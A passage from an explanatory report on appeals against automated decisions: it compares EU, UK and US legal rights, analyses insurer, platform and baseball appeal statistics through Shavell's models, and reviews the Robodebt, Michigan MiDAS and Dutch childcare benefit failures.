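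The act has large exemptions. It leaves out content moderation and fraud prevention technologies, although a false fraud alert can lock someone out of her bank account. It lists insurance and health care among the areas it covers, but exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers. That exemption doesn't apply to employment decisions. The act would therefore not help Weiss, who would have to rely on the appeals that US health insurance rules already give her.

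California's rules, which businesses must follow by the same date, apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" would not meet these conditions, but as in Europe, the affected person can rarely see whether the reviewer did more than that.

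Where California's rules apply, people can generally opt out of an automated decision in advance. A business can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, and further exceptions cover some hiring and work decisions. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, notes that Colorado's rights to correction and review instead arise after an unfavourable outcome. The opt-out is more useful to people who expect the software to misjudge them, for instance because of an unusual career, but more people learn about the software only after it has counted against them, and Colorado's approach suits them better.

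### Platforms and their workers

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the review of a contested decision rather than the original decision. If an online platform removes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

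Users have the same right to complain whether software or a person made the first decision, so they don't have to prove that it was software. A platform can let software handle millions of posts and use people where someone objects. But a token reviewer could be enough to make the decision on a complaint "not solely" automated, and staff may be able to supervise these decisions without reading each complaint. Small companies are generally exempt.

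The Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps, such as delivery couriers and drivers, combines both duties. Under Article 10, a person must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also have enough competent people to oversee their systems, and may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding an automated decision. Staff in the Polish employment offices lacked that protection, and some managers discouraged overrides.

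Article 11 lets workers request a review of a decision that software made or supported. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. This last duty is valuable because most appeal rights affect only one case.

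The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform, but courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### Deadlines, reasons and outside review

| Law | Who reviews | Time limit | Reasons | Outside the organisation |
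|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A person at the organisation | One month, or three in complex cases | The logic involved, on request | Data protection authority and courts |
| UK GDPR | A trained person with authority to change the decision | One month, or three in complex cases | An explanation of the individual decision | ICO and courts |
| Digital Services Act | Qualified staff must supervise | No fixed limit for the platform | With the first decision and with the reply | A certified body without binding powers, and courts |
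| Platform Work Directive | The platform | Two weeks | In writing, for serious decisions | National authorities and courts |
| Colorado | A trained person whom the company chooses | None for the review | Within 30 days of the decision | Attorney general |
| California | A person who can overturn the decision | 45 days for an explanation, or 90 with an extension | The logic and the outcome, on request | Privacy agency and attorney general |
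| Canada | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme | An explanation of how and why | Existing appeals and courts |

The time limits are too long for urgent decisions such as Weiss's. None of these laws has a general rule suspending a decision during review, so the review may come too late to prevent harm, a delay that Martha's Rule is meant to avoid.

A person who doesn't know why she was refused can hardly say what is wrong with the decision. The EU's highest court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority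 or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In Colorado, by contrast, a company can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so.

Regulators have begun to enforce the duty to explain. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining why software had refused credit card applications from customers with good credit.

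The AI Act's right to an explanation could fill a gap in the GDPR, since it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation. That would include many cases in which a human reviewer was meaningfully involved.

The Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body, usually for little or no money, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It cannot impose its decision, so it is not an arbiter in the sense used here. The Act requires only that both sides engage in good faith, so appeal records are needed to establish how often platforms comply with the decisions.

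Data protection authorities have binding powers, and the SCHUFA judgment confirms that courts can fully review their decisions on complaints. An authority can order a bank to explain why it refused a loan or to reconsider the refusal properly, but it would not normally order the bank to grant the loan.

People have even less control in Colorado, where only the attorney general can enforce the act's rights. Affected people cannot sue under the act, though they can still sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination. If the attorney general considers a violation fixable, a company generally gets 60 days to fix it before facing a lawsuit, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act provides $46,190 for the first budget year, on the assumption that the attorney general's department will need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, which would leave little time for individual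 complaints.

The US health insurance rules are older than all of these laws except Article 22's predecessors in European data protection law. They give Weiss a stronger appeal because the outside reviewer's ruling binds the insurer, whether the first refusal came from Hale or from a program.

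## What appeal records from insurers and platforms show

A right of appeal corrects mistakes only if people with good cases use it. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why appeals can be a cheap way to find errors. People who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was wrong. If those with good grounds appeal more often than the rest, reviewers can find a large share of the errors by reconsidering a small group of cases. Taking more care over first decisions would also reduce errors, but it would mean extra work in every case.

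### What an overturn rate can hide

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong. Patients appeal 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. Reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals they see and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Reversed | 54 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
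| Still in force | 46 | 895.5 | 941.5 |

The overturn rate is 58.5 out of 105 appeals, or about 56%, although only 10% of all refusals were wrong. Appeals were a good way of selecting cases for review, since 60 of the 105 appealed refusals were wrong, compared with about ten in a random sample of the same size. But 46 wrong refusals remain, 40 because the patient never appealed and six because the reviewer upheld them.

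A much worse insurer could have the same appeal record. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 refusals are wrong, but patients appeal only 15% of the wrong refusals and 7.5% of the right ones. Reviewers again see 60 wrong refusals and 45 right ones, and they reverse the same number, but 346 wrong refusals now remain. To tell the two insurers apart, somebody has to check refusals that nobody appealed.

### When the right people appeal

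In Shavell's model, people appeal if they expect to gain more than the appeal costs them. Suppose a stay in a rehabilitation facility is worth $10,000 to a patient. With the reversal rates above, an appeal is worth $9,000 on average after a wrong refusal and $1,000 after a correct one. If appealing costs $3,000 in time and fees, only patients who were wrongly refused appeal.

If it costs $500, everyone appeals, and a fee of $1,000 would deter those with weak cases. If it costs $10,000, nobody appeals, and a subsidy of $4,000 would bring back those with good ones. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the general condition as

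R_c > c > R_n,

where R_c is the expected return on an appeal if the decision was wrong, R_n the return if it was right, and *c* the cost.

A single fee can't deter only weak appeals, because appealing is harder for some patients than for others. A fee that stops a rich patient with a weak case may also stop a poor patient with a strong one. Patients may also misjudge their chances, especially if the refusal letter gives no reasons.

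In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Schwartz objected that if only people with good cases appeal, a judge could infer from the appeal itself that the first decision was wrong and reverse it without studying the case. Everyone who lost would then have a reason to appeal, and an appeal would no longer indicate that the decision was wrong. Shavell replied that judges are supposed to decide on the basis of what happened at the trial. The teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps a legal error, for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason. An insurer's internal reviewers are not restrained by such a tradition.

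### The threat of an appeal

The right to appeal can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) models a decision maker who wants to deviate from the right decision but can predict when someone will appeal. Suppose a patient should get 20 days of rehabilitation, but her insurer would prefer to pay for eight. If appealing would be as much of a burden to her as losing three days, the insurer grants 17, because with anything less she would appeal and get all 20. She doesn't appeal, but she still gets nine more days than she would without the right to appeal.

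Random audits could have a similar effect, but an auditor must carry some out, whereas in this model the possibility of an appeal is enough. A low number of appeals can therefore be a good sign, but it can also mean that appealing is too hard, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

The threat of appeal works less well if only one side can appeal, as in Social Security benefit disputes. Weiss will not complain if the insurer grants 30 days by mistake. Costs also add up across levels of appeal. If an outside review costs her the equivalent of another two days, the insurer can grant as few as 15.

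All this assumes that the insurer expects an appeal whenever it wrongly refuses care. The threat of appeal is weak if most patients accept refusals, whether justified or not, and an insurer that loses an appeal only has to pay for care it already owed.

### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare that private insurers run. Its members usually need prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval, for expensive care. KFF, a US health research organisation, gives the most complete figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 4.1 million requests fully or partly, for example by approving only ten of 14 therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

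That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 successes. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials, and some 3.7 million remained as they were.

HHS OIG (2022), the inspector general of the US health department, audited a random sample of insurers' denials from one week in June 2019. According to Advisory Board (2022), 13% of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. Insurers reversed only about 3%.

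In the same year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the real figures resemble the invented example. Out of 1,000 denials, about 130 were wrong and appeals changed a little over 60. Even if every change corrected a real error, about half of the wrong denials remained.

The insurers' trade association, AHIP, considered the audit misleading. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) quotes its argument that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 and that the auditors objected to just 33 of 247 denials. The first figure shows how often insurers deny requests, not how many denials are wrong. The second shows that the sample was small, but even with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, the error rate is far below the overturn rate. The audit also predates stricter rules that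 have required insurers to use Medicare's own coverage criteria since 2024.

An appeal can succeed even when the first decision was right on the information available. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. But the inspector general found cases in which insurers said documents were missing although the medical records in the file were sufficient.

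Comparing denial rates between insurers can also mislead, because some insurers receive more requests per member than others. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Elevance may require authorization for more services that it nearly always approves.

Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, which is close to granting every appeal, as in Schwartz's objection. If patients knew this and could appeal easily, nearly all of them would probably appeal. But no large insurer had more than a fifth of its denials appealed.

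### Did insurers become stricter in 2025?

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 2025 and adds two other markets, Medicaid managed care and the ACA Marketplace. Medicaid is public insurance mainly for people with low incomes, and insurers run the managed care part under contract with states. The Marketplace sells plans to individuals under the Affordable Care Act.

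| Market, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Automatic outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 43% | No |

The Medicare Advantage overturn rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) are not directly comparable. The 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, while the 2025 figure covers only those with at least 2.5% of the market. The 2025 figure also leaves out urgent requests, because most insurers did not publish appeal results for them. Insurers may also have counted differently for 2025, because the government seems to have clarified only in early 2026 that they should include outside reviews.

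The two figures also weight insurers differently. KFF could count appeals for 2024, but insurers only had to publish percentages for 2025, so KFF weighted those by enrolment. Suppose one insurer has nine million members, receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 40%, while another has one million members, receives 9,000 appeals and reverses 90%. Their combined overturn rate is 85% when weighted by number of appeals and 45% when weighted by enrolment.

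A similar effect probably lowered the 2025 figure. Kaiser Permanente has many members, but they appealed only 1.6% of their denials in 2024, so it had little influence on that year's rate. In 2025, its 40% overturn rate was weighted by its membership. A proposed federal rule would solve this problem by making insurers publish the underlying numbers.

Automatic independent review may explain the gap between the markets. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. The inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers look more closely at appeals and reverse more denials themselves. Shavell's 2006 model supports the idea, because automatic referral removes the patient's cost of the second appeal.

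Centene's figures fit this explanation. It reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% in the ACA Marketplace. UnitedHealth's figures fit less well, because it reversed 81% in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic review. The three markets also serve patients with different care needs, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to outside review.

Even if the suggestion is right, automatic review may improve only how the insurer handles appeals. An insurer that expects appeals against one denial in nine can deny claims freely at first, then reverse the few denials that people appeal. It would have more reason to make its first decisions carefully if the outside body also reviewed a random sample of denials that nobody had appealed.

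### What is known about AI's part

None of these statistics separate denials that involved software from the rest. KFF thinks AI and other technology partly explain why insurers now answer a typical request in about a day, but a quick answer could come from a program, a person or both. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. In January 2026, the government began testing AI for prior authorization of selected services under traditional Medicare in six states.

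The best-known allegations concern nH Predict, a program that projects how much care patients will need after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the company and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

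The company denies this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson who told Becker's that the tool is only a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. However, InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, or about five hours for a projected stay of 20 days.

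Both accounts could be true if employees formally make each decision but have little practical freedom to depart from the projection.

The court has not yet decided the case, but a judge dismissed several claims and allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to continue (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The central question is therefore whether the company kept its promises to members, rather than whether the program's projections are accurate. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August, the two sides were still arguing about whether damages could include part of the members' premiums (*Plaintiffs' Response to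 Motion to Amend*, 2026).

The most useful records would show how often employees departed from the projected number of days and how often reviewers reversed denials that followed the projection, but public appeal statistics include neither figure.

### Moderation decisions on social media

Appeals are far more common on online platforms. By February 2026, users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint procedures, according to European Commission figures in Pingen (2026), *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

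Complaining to a platform is free and usually quick, so in Shavell's terms *c* is low, and people with weak cases complain too. The lower overturn rate therefore doesn't mean that platforms make better first decisions than health insurers. The many reversals still help users, who would otherwise have had little chance of getting those posts and accounts back.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies that review disputes under the Digital Services Act, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, mostly about Facebook and Instagram. Its *Transparency Report* shows that, after reviewing the content, the centre overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

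The 59% therefore covers fewer than three in ten of the decisions. Assuming the centre judged the non-default cases correctly, the platforms were wrong in between 17% of all the disputes decided, if they were right in every default case, and 88%, if they were wrong in every one. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, because platforms determine which content the centre sees, and there is no reason to think they send a random selection.

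| What the user disputed | Decisions after a review of the content | Overturned | Share decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Nearly all |
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About two-thirds |
| Refusal to remove a reported post | More than 2,100 | 63% | About a third |

Reviews are rarest for suspended accounts, where users may have the most to lose, including photographs, contacts or income. The centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms reply that they can't find it, and others send only the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

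A default in the user's favour should encourage platforms to cooperate, since they lose if they send nothing. But the centre's decisions are not binding, so a user can win by default and still not get their account back. Decisions also took 65 days on average, which is a long time for someone who earns a living on the platform.

Overturn rates also depend on who brings the disputes. Organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left online that the centre reviewed, and won 68% of them. One of these organisations, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84%. These results show that experienced complainants can find many posts that break a platform's own rules. But because these groups know the rules and can choose clear violations, the 68% figure doesn't measure how often platforms mishandle reports about hate speech.

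The centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions in favour of these organisations. In the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or did not respond.

### Why a second reviewer reaches a different result

Sellers on online marketplaces also appeal, for instance when a marketplace restricts them because it suspects their goods are not genuine. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied a procedure in which one employee screens sellers' appeals and a second re-examines those the first rejected. The second reviewer often reaches a different result because of additional checks, such as looking up a supplier in a registry or verifying an invoice, so the first may have reasoned well from less evidence.

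This suggests that a marketplace or an insurer could prevent many appeals by making such checks earlier. It also explains why a language model does badly when predicting the second decision from the first reviewer's file. In the test by Du and colleagues, such a model agreed with human experts in 70.8% of cases. Agreement was 95.8% for a system that identified missing checks, could ask for more information and drew on similar past cases, and 96.3% once that system was in use.

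For example, the system can notify a seller that it couldn't verify a supplier and needs the original invoice, which is much more useful than a rejection without reasons. Agreement with the company's reviewers is a limited measure of quality, since the system will also learn their mistakes. Du and colleagues report no wrongful approvals in deployment. That protects the marketplace from dishonest sellers, but an honest seller would want to know how many of the system's rejections were wrong.

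### Baseball players who challenge the umpire

Insurers and platforms rarely know how many wrong decisions went unchallenged, but Major League Baseball does, because cameras track every pitch. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through a zone above home plate and a ball otherwise. Since 2026, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge that call immediately, and an automated system gives the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

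Here a machine rules on human decisions, the reverse of the usual arrangement. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,447 challenges from 1,974 games. The system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. Umpires were wrong on only about a fifth of all called pitches near an edge of the zone, so the overturn rate is again much higher than the error rate.

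Players left many wrong calls unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged it between 19% and 30% of the time, and the fielding side (the pitcher or catcher) between 31% and 65%. These professionals saw the pitch from close by and could appeal with a tap on the helmet. Appealing is much harder for a patient with a refusal letter, so it is unsurprising that most denials go unchallenged.

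Lee and colleagues also compared two predictions of whether a challenge would succeed, one based on the exact position of the pitch, which players can't measure, and one based only on information available to players at the time. Players' decisions followed the second prediction much more closely. Having only one challenge left made little difference, so players seem to have held back more because they lacked information than because they wanted to save challenges. However, they often didn't challenge even when the available information strongly favoured it.

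The fielding side may challenge more often because the catcher has a better view, although the data can't confirm this. If so, that would be a reason to let well-informed people appeal on behalf of others, as doctors do for patients and campaign groups do on social media.

Umpires also became less likely to call a strike when the most common type of fastball passed just outside the zone. They did so 25% of the time in 2026, down from an average of about 42% in earlier seasons. When it passed just inside the zone, they still wrongly called it a ball about 15% of the time. For the changeup, a slower pitch, that error rose from 13% to 18%. Umpires seem to have started picturing a smaller zone without becoming much better at judging where a pitch went.

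This fits Shavell's idea that the threat of appeal influences first decisions, but it doesn't prove it, because the league introduced a new official strike zone at the same time as the challenges, and both applied to all umpires at once. After losing a challenge, umpires adjusted their next calls near the same edge of the zone, but the effect did not reliably last until their next game. An organisation that wants its reviewers to learn from reversals may therefore have to repeat the feedback.

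### What people need to know to contest a decision

Yurrita and colleagues found with their fictional loan applicant that an explanation can make a refusal seem fairer. However, such an explanation may not give the person grounds for an appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* examines three common types of computer-generated explanation and argues that none can show that a particular decision was wrong.

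The best-known kind of explanation is the counterfactual, which describes a small change that would have led to a different result. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €10 more a month. She may reasonably object that €10 can't make her a worse risk than a neighbour who earns that much more and was approved. But if both cases should have the same result, the neighbour's approval could be the mistake. The explanation reveals a likely error in one of the two decisions, which isn't enough to reverse her refusal. A small difference can also justify different results, for instance when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18.

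Another type estimates how each fact about a person affected the result. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. That suggests the model's estimates are inaccurate for people like her, but she might still be unable to repay.

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that do justify a reversal by the decision maker's own standards:

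- **Wrong data.** If the bank recorded the wrong income, and the correct one would have led to approval, it can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. The applicant needs to see her data and to test what the model does with the right figure.
- **Facts the model ignores.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The model may have judged correctly from the essay alone, but the new evidence overrules it.
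- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong. Unless the bank has a reason to prefer the model it happened to use, the chance that this model misjudged her is at least 30%.

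Few applicants could obtain the third kind of evidence themselves, because only the developer can easily train 100 models. The paper proposes that organisations report this disagreement for each decision.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives a somewhat more hopeful account of counterfactuals. If a rejected job applicant learns that the program would have invited him to an interview had he been white, he has strong grounds for a complaint. But that explanation is hard to get because, as the paper points out, many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and an employer can choose a harmless one, such as "with another year of experience, you would have been invited."

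Checking each forbidden characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. A program might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but invite her if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. The paper therefore suggests letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Applicants who suspect discrimination could then test for it directly, though they would still need some idea of what to ask.

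The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the evidence needed to overturn a decision and the second is only about the evidence needed to trigger a review. A strange counterfactual could be enough to trigger a review, provided that the reviewer then looks for the stronger kinds of evidence. Both arguments are theoretical, so researchers still need to test whether people with access to such information would win more of the appeals they deserve to win.

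The causes of wrong denials identified in the inspector general's audit included criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, requests for unnecessary documents, and errors by staff and computer systems. A counterfactual could reveal one of these extra criteria, for example by telling a patient that the insurer would have approved a scan if she had first had an X-ray. But she could use this only if she also knew that Medicare doesn't require the X-ray. For the other causes, she would need a copy of her file and a list of the documents the insurer considered missing.

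## Government inquiries into automated decisions that went uncorrected

Appeal statistics record how often an organisation reverses its decisions, but not whether anyone then corrects the method that produced them. Government inquiries can find this out because they can demand internal documents and question officials under oath. The cases here, from Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, are well known because they were so severe, and they do not show how common such failures are.

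### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover overpaid social security benefits. Many of these benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the scheme took the income an employer had reported to the tax office for a longer period, such as a year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights.

A hypothetical student can claim a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200 (the real rules are more complicated). A shop employs her all year but gives her no shifts in the first half, when she claims the benefit. In the second half, she stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

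| While she claims | Income per fortnight | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Debt after 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real income | $0 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $200 | $600 | $5,200 |

Under the scheme, she would be presumed at fault and billed $5,720, including a 10% "recovery fee", although she owes nothing. The same calculation is accurate for someone with a steady wage.

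The software calculated what officials intended it to. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) summarises the findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, on their decisions. In December 2014, the department's own lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the government went ahead without changing the law. Officials also removed a human check in which compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious cases and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, and if they did not reply, the default outcome was a debt.

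The Australian government wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

### Rulings that stayed private

Recipients could appeal to an independent tribunal. At the first stage, hearings were private, the department did not usually take part, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then appeal to a second stage, where both took part and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

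Between 2016 and 2022, first-stage decision-makers questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that those who accepted it had not considered the legal rules that might make averaging unlawful.

In March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department left two of the questions unanswered and did not attend. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and ruled against the scheme four more times that year.

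The department's lawyers found no legal error in rulings against averaging and therefore no reason to appeal. But the department kept using the method, on the grounds that some tribunal members accepted it. In May 2018, an internal recommendation advised against challenging one ruling because an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

Applicants who won had no reason to take their cases further, and the department did not tell later applicants or tribunal members about the earlier rulings. Successful appeals therefore helped only the people who brought them, and the scheme continued. Because there was about one ruling on averaging for every 800 people affected, the department could lose most of its cases and still collect most of the money.

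The department also failed to act on the warnings. Its secretary, the most senior official, did not know about the rulings against averaging, despite a legal duty to consider relevant tribunal decisions. The official who ran internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). In August 2018, outside solicitors also concluded in draft advice that averaging was impermissible. Nobody had the advice finalised, and the scheme ran for almost two more years.

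### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the MiDAS program made fraud findings for Michigan's unemployment agency. A federal appeals court described the procedure, as the claimants alleged it, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When records did not match, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could automatically receive a fraud finding. The claimants also alleged that the program spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks of that quarter, much as Robodebt did with longer periods.

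The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but this did little to help those who had not seen the notice. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The program could detect a discrepancy between two records, but a discrepancy doesn't show that anyone lied. The people who designed the procedure decided to treat a failure to respond as evidence of fraud.

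In 2017, the agency did what health insurers rarely do and reviewed cases that nobody had appealed. The Small Business Association of Michigan reports the results:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the program referred the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

This is unusually direct evidence that people may leave wrong decisions unchallenged. Human involvement was also not enough to prevent wrong decisions, since the agency reversed almost half of the findings that investigators had handled. Investigators made fewer mistakes than the program, but this may be because they received different cases.

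An earlier review found a higher error rate, 93%. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that this review covered 22,427 of 53,633 automated findings. The remaining cases could have had a different error rate.

A claimant whose fraud determination was reversed could still owe money. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), only 5% of the reversals by May 2017 were made because there had been no overpayment. Many of the others may have been honest mistakes. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of reversed cases, partly because it had often not collected the penalty. By August, it was refunding more than $20.8 million in total, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination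 cases* (2017).

Claimants sued the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in 2015, and in 2022 the state's supreme court allowed them to seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) then announced a settlement over wages and tax refunds that the state had seized without due process. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved the settlement in January 2024, with $20 million for about 3,000 people. The average is less than $7,000 per person, and the approval came more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

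### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. An algorithm helped choose whom to investigate, but the size of the debts depended on the law and how officials and judges applied it.

Suppose a parent's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 80%, so she must pay €2,000 herself, but she can prove only €1,900 of her payments. A proportionate rule would recalculate the benefit as 80% of €9,900 and reclaim €80. Under the "all or nothing" approach, she would have had to repay all €8,000.

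The risk model scored applications, and those with the highest scores went to an employee for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the employee did not learn why a score was high. Officials also treated parents as suspicious without using the model. NL Times (2020) reports that dual nationality was one reason for suspicion and that parents lost their benefits without explanation.

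Under a fairer law, the parent in the example would have lost €80 and some time if the model had wrongly selected her. The strict law could have ruined other parents who had made small mistakes, even if the model had been perfect.

Parents could go to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict approach until October 2019. It later apologised for doing so for too long, according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021). In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised in a memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act.

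*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, blames all three branches of government. Parliament passed poor laws, officials acted unlawfully, and judges failed to protect people although they knew the consequences. Agencies also shared unsubstantiated risk scores, which worsened the harm. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

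### Where the appeal routes failed

| | Robodebt | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An income figure to explain or correct | A questionnaire that many people may not have seen | Benefits stopped without reasons |
| Burden of proof | On the recipient | On the claimant | On the parent, for every cost |
| Suspension during an appeal | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | An objection did not automatically restart payments |
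| Did repeated reversals reach someone who could stop the system? | No, the secretary did not hear of them | Not in time, and thousands of wrong findings had no appeal | Courts mostly upheld the decisions, so there were few reversals to pass on |

Each case would have needed a different remedy. Publishing the Australian rulings would have helped other recipients and exposed the scheme. Publishing rulings in Michigan would have done little for people who never saw a notice, but an early audit of unappealed findings could have revealed the problem. Dutch parents needed the law to be changed or interpreted differently, because further appeals would otherwise mostly have failed.

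In all three cases, the burden of proof fell on the person, who had to disprove the alleged debt, often with payslips or receipts from years earlier. An agency that has to prove a debt before collecting it must look at the evidence at least once.

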